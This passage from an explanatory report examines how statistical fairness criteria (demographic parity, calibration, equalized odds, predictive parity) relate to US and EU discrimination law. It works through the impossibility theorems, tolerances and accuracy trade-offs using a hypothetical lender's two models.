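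Even a strong overall correlation can hide a difference between groups. The psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed a way to look for one in *Test Bias* (1968), a study of whether admission test scores predicted the grades of Black and white students equally well at three colleges. The method starts with a single line that predicts grades from scores for all students together. The test is biased if the line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for one group. In its strict form, the Cleary rule requires

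E[Y − Ŷ(x) given X = x, G] = 0 for every score x and every group G

where Y is the grade a student earned and Ŷ(x) is the grade that the line predicts from score x. At two of the colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the groups. At the third, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

If the outcome is yes or no and the score is a probability, the Cleary rule becomes calibration within groups. The Guidelines' provision on test unfairness is very similar. It applies when a group characteristically scores lower on a test but the difference in scores does not appear in job performance. An employer can demonstrate unfairness by showing that members of a group perform better or worse on the job than their scores would indicate, compared with members of other groups. Like calibration, this compares people from different groups who have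 the same score.

Predictive parity is a coarser test than calibration because it compares everyone above the cutoff at once. Model 1 fails it even though its score is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who checked only precision would wrongly conclude that the score meant different things in different groups. Calibration is therefore the better match for the Guidelines' provision.

Robert Thorndike argued in *Concepts of Culture-Fairness* (1971) that a test can predict performance equally well for two groups and still put one at a large disadvantage. Suppose test scores and job performance follow bell curves in groups A and B, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, and the same line predicts performance equally well for both. B's average score is one standard deviation below A's, so the line correctly predicts that B's average performance is half a standard deviation below A's. The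 employer sets the cutoff at A's average score and counts anyone above A's average performance as a good worker.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would be good workers | 50% | 31% |
| Selected | 50% | 16% |
| Good workers who are selected (true positive rate) | 67% | 32% |
| Selected applicants who are good workers (precision) | 67% | 61% |

The test satisfies the Cleary rule, yet a good worker from group B is only about half as likely to get the job as a good worker from group A. The score gap is twice the performance gap because the test misses much of what makes a good worker. Thorndike thought a fair employer would select from each group in proportion to the share who would succeed. The Guidelines' wording about score differences that do not appear in performance could cover part of this concern, but their method for showing unfairness follows Cleary.

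If the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, employers will also lose the clearest federal guidance on checking whether a test predicts equally well for each group. The agency's agenda projected that the rescission would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. The government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

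### Why equalized odds has no statutory counterpart

No major discrimination statute requires equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates. One reason is that calculating these rates requires data on true outcomes. Demographic parity doesn't require such data, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, think this is why many legal frameworks rely on it. The history of the four-fifths rule supports their view, since its drafters wanted a test that enforcement staff could calculate easily. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors compare base rates before relying on selection rates, because when base rates differ, a useful model cannot equalize both selection rates and error rates.

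Nachbar adds a doctrinal reason in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, arguing that discrimination law is a constraint on what firms may do, not a quantity for them to optimize. On this view, a court decides whether a firm had an acceptable reason for a decision process, and neither a gap in error rates nor a gap in selection rates settles that. This account fits disparate treatment well, but it fits Title VII's disparate impact provisions less well because an employer can violate them by refusing to adopt an alternative practice with a smaller disparity.

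The best legal argument for error rates is that disparate impact law is meant to protect qualified workers, and the true positive rate measures how often qualified people are selected. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court noted that employees who had never taken the disputed tests were doing their jobs satisfactorily, so the tests would have excluded capable people. Burrows describes the disparate impact provisions as protecting qualified workers. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the proper comparison is generally with the qualified people in the relevant labour market, and a selection rate among qualified people looks much like a true positive rate.

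The resemblance is only partial. Courts usually treat people as qualified if they have the licence or experience that a job requires, which an employer can check in advance. Under equalized odds, people count as qualified if they would have performed well in the job, which nobody observes for rejected applicants. The argument also supports only half of the criterion, because it gives no reason to equalize the rate at which employers accept unqualified applicants.

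Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that fairness is mainly about how decision-makers treat people. On her account, error rates concern that treatment, while calibration and predictive parity concern what a decision-maker should believe about a person. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues argue in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) that the law generally prohibits discrimination without favouring one metric, and that courts are used to balancing rights that cannot all be fully satisfied. They propose an algorithm that adjusts scores towards a weighted mix of calibration and equal average scores across groups for people with the same true outcome. Their approach seems most plausible under European law, where proportionality already involves balancing, but a judge would still have to choose the weights.

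A gap in error rates is best treated as a reason to investigate. In Thorndike's example, the gap shows that an imprecise test places a heavy burden on capable people in B, which selection rates alone do not show. But the gap does not prove that the test is biased, because it arises even though the test predicts equally well for both groups.

### "Particular disadvantage" in European law

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the directives' phrase "particular disadvantage" in the *CHEZ* case (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court explained that a practice meets the test if it disadvantages people of one ethnic origin in particular, even if the disadvantage is not serious or obvious.

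European courts sometimes compare rates. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), British workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court of Justice doubted that this gap, a ratio of 0.89, was large enough by itself, but added that a smaller gap could suffice if it persisted for a long time. Britain's highest court then found the gap sufficient but held that the government had justified the rule.

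British judges also use significance tests. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service test at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and there was a 0.1% likelihood of this happening by chance. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why the test disadvantaged them.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reviewed the European case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) and found no consistent rule for measuring disadvantage. They propose that firms and courts start from a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity. For a protected group, the basic disparity is

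DD = (group's share of rejected applicants) − (group's share of accepted applicants)

A positive number means that the group makes up more of the rejected applicants than of the accepted ones. The conditional version repeats this calculation among people who are alike on some legitimate factor. Amazon, which added the measure to its SageMaker Clarify software, averages the results by the number of people in each subgroup:

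CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of applicants in subgroup i and n is the total. As an invented example, suppose that a European bank offers small and large loans, and that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply.

| | Men approved | Women approved | DD for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 560 of 800 (70%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | −0.04 |
| Large loans | 60 of 200 (30%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | −0.04 |
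| All loans | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 430 of 1,000 (43%) | +0.19 |

Overall, women make up 60% of the rejected applicants and 41% of the accepted ones, which looks like a large disadvantage. Within each type of loan, however, women do slightly better than men, and the conditional disparity is −0.04. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Women's overall approval rate is lower because most of them applied for large loans, which the bank rejects more often.

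Whether the reversal clears the bank depends on why women applied for larger loans. If they wanted more expensive cars, it makes sense to condition on loan size. If bank staff steered them towards large loans, conditioning on size would hide the discrimination. Income is a harder case because it affects repayment but may also reflect unequal pay. Wachter and colleagues reasonably leave the choice of factors to judges and policymakers, but this means two experts can calculate the measure correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

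The measure is a version of demographic parity, and the Court of Justice has not adopted it as a legal test.

### From legal test to criterion

| Legal test | Closest criterion or quantity | Settled law or scholars' reading? |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate impact, first step | Demographic parity, with a tolerance | Settled that courts compare selection rates; the four-fifths threshold is only agency guidance |
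| A single stage of selection (*Teal*) | Demographic parity at that stage | Settled for pass-or-fail stages; unclear for inputs to a model |
| Job-relatedness | How well the test measures or predicts what the job requires; no comparison between groups | Settled as a requirement; its strictness is in dispute |
| Test unfairness in the Uniform Guidelines | Calibration within groups; predictive parity as a rough check | Agency guidance that the EEOC plans to rescind; the match with calibration is a scholars' reading |
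| Less discriminatory alternative | Difference in selection rates between two practices that meet the same need | Settled in outline under Title VII |
| Disparate treatment | None of the four criteria; the reason for the decision matters | Settled |
| Particular disadvantage (EU and Britain) | Demographic parity, sometimes among comparable people | Settled that courts may compare rates; conditional demographic disparity is a scholars' proposal |
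| No existing test | Equalized odds | Scholars' argument only |

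## Why can the criteria not all hold at once, and how much tolerance removes the conflict?

When two groups have different base rates, a model that makes mistakes will fail at least one of the statistical criteria. This follows from arithmetic, so better training methods cannot avoid it. Allowing gaps of a few percentage points often removes the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision. It helps much less with the four-fifths rule, because when base rates are far apart, making the model more accurate moves the selection rates further apart.

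### Chouldechova's identity

The hypothetical lender's Model 1 gives groups A and B equal error rates but unequal precision. Model 2 gives them equal precision but unequal false positive rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) contains the equation that relates precision to error rates.

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. Of these, pN would repay and (1 − p)N would default. The lender approves TPR × pN good borrowers and FPR × (1 − p)N bad ones, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If PPV (positive predictive value) stands for precision, the ratio of bad to good borrowers among those approved is (1 − PPV)/PPV, which gives

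FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lender's numbers fit:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both models | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Group B, Model 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Group B, Model 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The lender cannot change p/(1 − p), which depends only on who applied. If it differs between two groups with the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ. The one exception is a lender that approves only people who are certain to repay. It would have 100% precision and no false positives in either group, even if it turned away some good borrowers, but few lenders have data good enough to do this.

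The equation is easier to interpret as odds. Before any decision, the odds that an applicant would repay are 600 to 400 in A and 400 to 600 in B, so they are 2.25 times as high in A. If the model has equal error rates in both groups, approval multiplies each group's odds by the same number, TPR/FPR. The odds among approved borrowers are therefore still 2.25 times as high in A, however good the model is.

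### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was trying to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to score how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, which is predictive parity.

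Both had measured correctly. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. "Positive" here means reoffending, so a false positive is the harmful mistake. With those base rates, a model with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova also found large gaps in error rates at a higher cutoff for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

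The identity shows that Northpointe could not have kept predictive parity while equalizing the error rates. But it gives no reason to prefer predictive parity, and it doesn't show that the gap in error rates had to be as large as it was.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity is about decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about scores. They combined calibration within groups with two further conditions:

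- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in every group.

For scores, the balance conditions are the equivalent of equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

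The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Under the balance conditions, both groups have the same x and the same y. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p. That average also combines y and x in proportion to the two kinds of borrower, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For group A this means x = 1.5 × (1 − y), and for group B it means x = 0.67 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, so that every good borrower scores 100% and every bad one scores 0%. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. Even then, the only score that satisfies all three conditions may be a useless one that gives everybody the same number.

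The calibrated score behind Model 1 illustrates the theorem by failing both balance conditions: good borrowers have an average score of 70% in A and 56% in B, and bad borrowers 45% in A and 29% in B. Yet Model 1's decisions have exactly equal error rates. The theorem allows this because it restricts only the scores, not how a lender uses them. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 the conditions under which a calibrated score can support decisions with equal error rates. A lender that equalizes error rates this way gives up equal precision, as Model 1 does.

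Kleinberg and colleagues also treat base rates as fixed. But if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, the rule can affect who repays. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proves that some rules then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. A lender would need to know how its applicants respond to incentives before it could rely on this result.

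### Where demographic parity fits

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simple reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives the formula that Bargh and colleagues use:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

For Model 1 this is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 points. The gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR, in which case a good borrower is no more likely to get a loan than a bad one. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank with two groups of mortgage applicants, whose base rates are 33% and 10%. The bank preselects 30% of the good applicants and 30% of the bad ones in each group, which satisfies both criteria but identifies good borrowers no better than a lottery would.

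Demographic parity and predictive parity are easier to combine, although people often describe them as incompatible. The relevant equation appears in Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*:

p = s × PPV + (1 − s) × FOR

Here s is the selection rate, and FOR, the false omission rate, is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. If two groups have the same selection rate and the same precision, the whole difference in their base rates must come from the rejected applicants.

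For example, the score behind Model 2 gives 600 applicants in A and 400 in B an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose the lender approves all 400 in B but uses a lottery to choose 400 of the 600 in A. It now approves 40% of each group, with 80% precision in both. The score's calibration is unchanged because the lender has changed only its decision rule. But 47% of the rejected applicants in A would have repaid, compared with 13% in B, and applicants who would repay have a 53% chance of getting a loan in A and an 80% chance in B. The lender also rejects some people in A while approving people in B with the same score, which could expose it to a disparate treatment claim. If the lender instead approved 600 people in each group, its precision in B would fall to 60%.

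The combination becomes impossible if false omission rates must match as well. Benger and Ligett define predictive parity in this stricter way, and their equation then implies that

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates / (PPV − FOR)

This stricter form of predictive parity requires both groups to have the same precision (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR). Because PPV − FOR is less than 1 for any imperfect model, the groups' selection rates must then differ by more than their base rates do. In group A, precision is 80% and the false omission rate is 30%. To match both rates in group B, the lender could approve only 200 of its 1,000 applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. Under equalized odds, by contrast, selection rates differ by less than base rates do.

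The conflicts are stronger for scores than for decisions. A calibrated score must average 60% in A and 40% in B, so it cannot have the same distribution in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of independence, separation and sufficiency. The table compares this result with what is possible for decisions.

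| Pair of criteria, with unequal base rates | For a score | For yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection and equal error rates | Only if the score carries no information | Only if good and bad borrowers have the same chance |
| Equal error rates and equal meaning | Only if the score predicts perfectly | Only if no approved borrower defaults |
| Equal selection and equal meaning | Impossible | Possible for precision alone, but not if false omission rates must match too |

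*Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) covers a broader set of combinations. It examines which of seven common definitions for yes-or-no decisions can hold together across a range of base rates. Every pair can, but only five of the 35 possible sets of three can, and no set of four can. That leaves twelve compatible combinations, seven pairs and five sets of three, to which no other definition can be added.

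Their count includes even classifiers that ignore the outcome. Demographic parity appears in only one of the five sets of three, together with the two halves of equalized odds, and that set describes the kind of lottery in Bargh and colleagues' example. A developer who wants a useful model and exact demographic parity can therefore satisfy at most one other definition from the list.

### Allowing small gaps

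Nobody can measure a rate exactly, so most auditors would not demand exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it rules out very little. If each of their conditions may be off by 5%, the proof requires only that the base rates lie within about 32 points of each other or that people with the outcome score at least 68% on average. The lender's base rates are 20 points apart, so the approximate theorem does not constrain the lender.

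Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant and uses Model 1 for heads and Model 2 for tails. Both models treat group A identically, so A's results stay the same. In group B, the lender can expect to approve 450 people, of whom 130 default. The true positive rates are equal, the false positive rates are 0.30 for A and 0.22 for B, and precision is 80% for A and 71% for B. A tolerance of nine points resolves the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. But the impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

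A tolerance of five points would not be enough at this level of accuracy. If A's results stay the same, the lender could at best reach a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.25 in B, and B's precision would still be only 69%.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied such tolerances systematically. They call the set of error rates that satisfy all the chosen criteria within a tolerance the "fairness region". For equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal overall accuracy, they found a formula for its size:

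size = 4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

where γ is the tolerance and d is the gap in base rates. With a tolerance of five points and the lender's gap of 20 points, the region covers 75% of all possible combinations of the two error rates. With a tolerance of one point, it covers 19%.

These figures make the problem look easier than it is, because equal accuracy is a weak requirement. Model 1 classifies 76% of applicants in A and 74% in B correctly, so it falls inside the region despite a 16-point gap in precision. For precision, Bell and colleagues found no formula and used a computer to count, in steps of one percentage point, the combinations of rates that meet the criteria. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. These combinations were most common when both base rates were near 50%. With a tolerance of five points, they were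 still fairly common for base rates up to 20 points apart.

Bell and colleagues then looked at five real datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes screening and an American census survey. These gave 32 pairs, each combining an outcome with a protected or social trait. For each pair, they tested whether they could select a given share of people so that false positive rates, false negative rates and precision all roughly matched across groups, without lowering overall precision below a preset 70%. This was possible for at least some shares in 29 of the 32 pairs, including 15 where it was possible for every share they tried.

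| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Shares selected that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese loan default, women and men | 21% and 24% | All |
| Taiwanese loan default, three education levels | 11% to 25% | None |
| Ukrainian language exam, girls and boys | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam, urban and rural pupils | 9% and 27% | None |
| American incomes, four racial groups | 25% to 45% | 5% to 50% |
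| Diabetes, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |

In the experiment, the computer selected people using their true outcomes, which no lender knows in advance. The experiment therefore proved that a fair selection exists in the data, but not that a model could learn to find it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model remains an open problem. They also did not require equal selection rates, so the 29 successes do not show that a model could pass the four-fifths rule as well.

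Bell and colleagues also used a looser tolerance in their experiments than the five points in their analysis. They required each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. They had a good reason to use ratios, since a five-point tolerance would treat false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% as equal. But ratios allow large gaps when rates are high. With group A as the reference, Model 1 passes all three tests despite the 16-point gap in precision that started the conflict, because its precision in B is exactly 0.8 times its precision in A. With group B as the reference, the ratio is 1.25 and Model 1 fails.

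*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding a good compromise. It sorts an existing model's scores into bins and moves some people to nearby bins at random. It searches for the smallest overall movement that keeps demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity within tolerances that the developer chooses. Hsu and colleagues report that the method improved all three at once with little loss of performance.

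The tolerances apply to each bin separately, so gaps can add up. With ten bins and a tolerance of two points, the shares of two groups above a middle cutoff could differ by as much as ten points. That might be harmless if the lender approves half of its applicants, but not if it approves one in ten. The method also moves people between bins with different probabilities for each group, so two people with the same original score can face different odds because of their race or sex.

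### Better prediction and the four-fifths rule

Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the theorem, so a developer might hope that a better model would solve the problem. Suppose the lender replaces Model 1 with a much more accurate model that still has equal error rates.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Accurate model, group A | Accurate model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
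| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Approved and repay | 480 | 320 | 570 | 380 |
| Approved and default | 120 | 180 | 20 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Impact ratio | | 0.83 | | 0.69 |

The gap in precision falls from 16 points to about 4, so the accurate model meets the five-point tolerance that Model 1 could not. But the impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.69, so the lender now fails the four-fifths rule. In B, 60 more good borrowers get loans, but the lender stops approving 150 people who would have defaulted. In A, these two changes nearly cancel out.

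Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision, but worsens the conflict between equal error rates and the four-fifths rule. As a model with equal error rates approaches perfect accuracy, its impact ratio approaches the ratio of the base rates, which here is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, below the 0.8 the rule requires. Model 1 passes the rule only because its error rates are high.

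For these base rates, it is possible to calculate exactly how accurate the lender can afford to be. With equal error rates, the impact ratio stays at 0.8 or above only if

(0.4 × TPR + 0.6 × FPR) / (0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR) ≥ 0.8

which simplifies to TPR/FPR ≤ 3.5. A good borrower can be at most 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as a bad one. At that limit, precision is 84% in A and 70% in B. So a lender that wants equal error rates and an impact ratio of at least 0.8 cannot reduce the gap in precision below 14 points, however much data it collects.

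Defrance and De Bie likewise found that the four-fifths rule is compatible with each of the other definitions on its own, since each can hold even with exact demographic parity. Adding more definitions can reduce the range of levels at which the rule can be met, and no set of three can hold at every level of the rule.

The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are. If the lower base rate is at least 0.8 times the higher one, any model with equal error rates that does better than chance will pass the test of having an impact ratio of at least 0.8. In a loan market where 96% of one group and 94% of another repay, even a perfect model would have an impact ratio of 0.98. The conflict is most serious for outcomes that are much more common in one group, such as scoring above a demanding standard on a job test.

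### Would a court accept these tolerances?

American law provides only two numerical benchmarks, the four-fifths rule and the Supreme Court's two or three standard deviations, and both concern selection rates.

| Legal test | Stated tolerance |
|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Impact ratio of 0.8 |
| Statistical significance | Two or three standard deviations; no fixed size of gap |
| Test unfairness in the Uniform Guidelines | No permitted gap in calibration or precision |
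| Particular disadvantage (EU and Britain) | None |
| EU AI Act | None |
| Equal error rates | No legal test, so no tolerance |

The tolerances in the papers do not come from these sources. Bell and colleagues call a five-point margin reasonable in many contexts and advise developers to choose the margin with stakeholders and subject experts. Applying that margin to selection rates would give a lender little protection against a claim. With 1,000 applicants in each group and approval rates near 50%, a five-point gap is 2.2 standard deviations, which is enough to support a claim. With 200 in each group, the same gap is only one standard deviation. At low approval rates, a five-point gap can also produce an impact ratio of 0.5.

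Using a ratio of 0.8 for every criterion has no better legal basis. The ratio comes from a rule about selection rates, and even for selection rates, the courts in the Boston hair-test case (0.99) and *Seymour-Smith* (0.89) did not treat a ratio above 0.8 as settling the question.

Hsu and colleagues advise setting the tolerance for demographic parity above the sampling error in the estimated rates. That error is roughly one divided by the square root of the group's size, or about three percentage points for 1,000 applicants. This approach is closer to how courts reason about evidence because, like a significance test, it allows a larger tolerance for smaller groups. But it sets only a minimum tolerance and does not set the maximum, which a court would want to know.

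The law can be more lenient than the researchers about precision and error rates. Model 1's 16-point gap in precision is 5.9 standard deviations, so it is clearly not due to chance. But Model 1's score is perfectly calibrated, so the gap is not unfair under the Uniform Guidelines. The accurate model's four-point gap is also statistically significant, at 2.8 standard deviations, and it would not be unfair either if that model's score were calibrated.

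The accurate model's main legal problem is its selection rates. With 1,000 applicants in each group, an impact ratio of 0.69 is eight standard deviations from equality, which is more than any of the proposed tolerances would allow. The lender would have to defend the gap as a business necessity. The model's accuracy would be unusually strong evidence for that defense, because it correctly identifies 95% of good borrowers and wrongly classifies only 5% of bad borrowers as good.

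## Does reducing a disparity cost accuracy or calibration?

A lender that defends a disparity as a business necessity will usually argue that reducing it would make its model less accurate. The argument is sound if the model already makes the best predictions that the available data allow, because no change to its decisions can then improve them. But few deployed models are that good, and developers can often find another model that is about as accurate and has a smaller disparity, though this isn't guaranteed. Calibration is easier to keep than accuracy, since a lender can change who gets a loan without changing anyone's score.

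### Scores, decisions and profit

People who argue about what is lost by reducing a disparity often measure different things. The accuracy of a score is how close its probabilities are to what happens. A common measure is the mean squared error, in which an applicant given an 80% chance of repaying contributes (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if they repay and (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64, if they default. The accuracy of decisions is the share of applicants whom the lender rightly approves or rejects. Profit also depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

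The hypothetical lender's two models differ on all of these. In the table, a repaid loan earns one unit.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the score | 0.178 | 0.155 |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 80% |
| Profit if a default costs one unit | 500 | 600 |
| Profit if a default costs three units | −100 | 200 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but Model 1's score contains less information about group B. A score that gave everyone their group's base rate would also be calibrated, with an error of 0.24.

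The 100 extra loans to group B under Model 1 all default, which lowers accuracy by only five percentage points. But if a default costs the lender three times what a repaid loan earns, those loans turn the lender's profit into a loss.

### When the score is already as good as it can be

*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known argument that fairness constraints make decisions worse on average. It assumes a score that gives each person's true probability of the outcome, given everything the decision-maker knows. The best rule is then a single cutoff for everyone, because any other rule approves somebody below the cutoff or rejects somebody above it, and those decisions have worse results on average. A single cutoff generally produces different selection rates and error rates in groups with different levels of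 risk. When they differ, equalizing them requires separate cutoffs, which are worse on average than the single one.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" (2017) uses COMPAS data from Broward County to estimate how fairness constraints would affect violent crime if a court detained 30% of defendants before trial. If the court detained Black and white defendants at equal rates, released defendants would commit an estimated 9% more violent crime than if it applied the same risk cutoff to everyone. If it equalized false positive rates instead, the estimated increase would be 7%.

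The lender can calculate in the same way how much accuracy it would lose by reducing the disparity. Suppose Model 2's score is the best anyone could build from the lender's data. It gives 600 people in A and 400 in B an 80% chance of repaying, and the lender approves all of them. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8 with the fewest extra mistakes, the lender would also approve 80 of the 100 people in B who score 30%. Of these, 24 would repay and 56 would default, so accuracy would fall from 80% to 78.4%. The most accurate way to reach exact demographic parity would be to approve 500 people from each group, which would lower accuracy to 75%.

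Model 1 also gets 75% of decisions right, but its impact ratio is only 0.83. Most of the accuracy the lender loses by switching to Model 1 is therefore due to its worse score, not to the smaller disparity. Someone who compared only those two models would greatly overestimate how much accuracy the lender must give up to pass the four-fifths rule.

The change that reduces accuracy least may not be the one that reduces profit least. If a default costs three units, approving those 80 people in B cuts the lender's profit from 200 to 56. The lender could instead leave approvals in group B unchanged and approve only 500 people in A, chosen by lottery from the 600 who score 80%. The impact ratio would again be 0.8, and profit would be 180. Accuracy would be lower, at 77%, and no additional people in group B would get loans. A lender that cares only about profit and the ratio would choose the lottery.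 Both options risk a disparate treatment claim.

How much accuracy a lender loses also depends on how many people are near the cutoff. Suppose 100 people in group B scored 48% and the cutoff was 50%. Approving them would add 48 good loans and 52 bad ones, so accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points while the impact ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The first steps towards equal approval rates usually reduce accuracy the least, because a sensible lender starts with the people it was least sure about rejecting. The argument from an ideal score proves that accuracy falls, but the loss may be too small for a business to notice.

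### Keeping a score calibrated

None of these changes affects calibration. A conflict with calibration arises when the scores themselves must treat groups alike, for example by giving good borrowers the same average score in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score cannot equalize these averages across groups for both good and bad borrowers. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens if a developer equalizes them for only good or only bad borrowers.

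They found that it is possible, but only if the developer withholds information. The developer picks people at random from the group for which the score works better and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. Under Model 2, good borrowers' scores average 70% in group A and 67.5% in group B. To close the gap, the developer would replace the scores of a random quarter of group A with 60%, A's base rate. Good borrowers in A would then average 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 60% = 67.5%.

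The new score is still calibrated. The lottery picks 250 people without regard to whether they would repay, so about 60% of them would, which matches their new score. But 150 of these people had scored 80%. If the lender's cutoff is 75%, they all lose their loans, and 120 of them would have repaid. Nobody in group B is better off. The other gap, between the average scores of bad borrowers in each group, also widens, because A's average rises from 45% to 49% while B's stays at 22%.

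Pleiss and colleagues called their findings unsettling, and a court seems unlikely to want a lender to use this lottery. It harms creditworthy people in one group so that the group's error rate matches the other's. A better way to close the gap is to improve the predictions for group B, perhaps by collecting more data on it.

### Model multiplicity

The argument that reducing a disparity lowers accuracy depends on the lender already having the best possible score. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as which sample of past customers to use or which random numbers to start from. Different choices often produce models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose one credit model relies on the length of an applicant's credit history and another on rent payments. Both might be right about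 80% of applicants, but the second might approve many more people from a group whose members tend to have short credit histories.

Laufer and colleagues argue that a developer can therefore often choose, from a set of equally accurate models, one with a smaller disparity. They also proved a theorem about when such an alternative can exist. It measures a rule's usefulness to the firm as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

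where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates for all applicants together and λ is the weight on false positives. If group A has the higher base rate, a rule with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists if and only if the firm's current utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min[n_A/n₊, λ × n_B/n₋] × (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of good and bad borrowers, and p_A and p_B are the base rates.

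The lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, and 1,000 good and 1,000 bad borrowers overall. With λ = 1, the threshold is 1 − 1 × 0.20, or 0.8. Model 2 approves 800 of the good borrowers and 200 of the bad ones, so its utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. That is below the threshold, so some rule with equal selection rates has the same utility.

The proof idea is to start from perfect decisions and make the fewest mistakes needed to equalize approvals between the groups. A perfect rule would approve 600 people in A and 400 in B. Approving 200 bad borrowers in B would bring both groups to 600, while rejecting 200 good borrowers in A would bring both to 400. Either way, utility is 0.8 and the lender gets 90% of its decisions right. Model 2 gets only 80% right, well below that limit.

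These rules use information about who will repay, which no lender has. The table separates what the lender could do with Model 2's existing score from what would require a better model.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | Correct decisions | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 80% | Existing score |
| Four-fifths rule | 600 | 480 | 0.80 | 78.4% | Existing score, separate cutoffs |
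| Equal selection | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 75% | Existing score, separate cutoffs |
| Four-fifths rule, no loss | 550 | 450 | 0.82 | 80% | Slightly better predictions |
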